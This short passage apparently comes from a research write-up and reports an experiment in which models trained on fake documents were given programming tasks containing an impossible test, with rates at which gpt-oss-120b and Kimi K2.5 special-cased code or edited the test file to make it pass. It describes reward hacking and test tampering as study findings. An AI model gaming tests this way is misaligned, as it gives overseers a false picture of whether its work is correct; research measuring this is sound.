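Højmark and colleagues gave Redwood's cheating models programming problems that included a test no correct program could pass, because it contradicted another test. After training on the fake documents, gpt-oss-120b made the impossible test pass in 39 per cent of attempts, compared with 16 per cent for the unmodified model. The trained model usually did this by writing a special case into its program, and it edited the test file in only 2 per cent of attempts. Kimi K2.5 edited the test file in 13 per cent. Both editing rates are far below the 70 per cent that Turner's prediction requires, even if editing the tests counts as tampering with reward.
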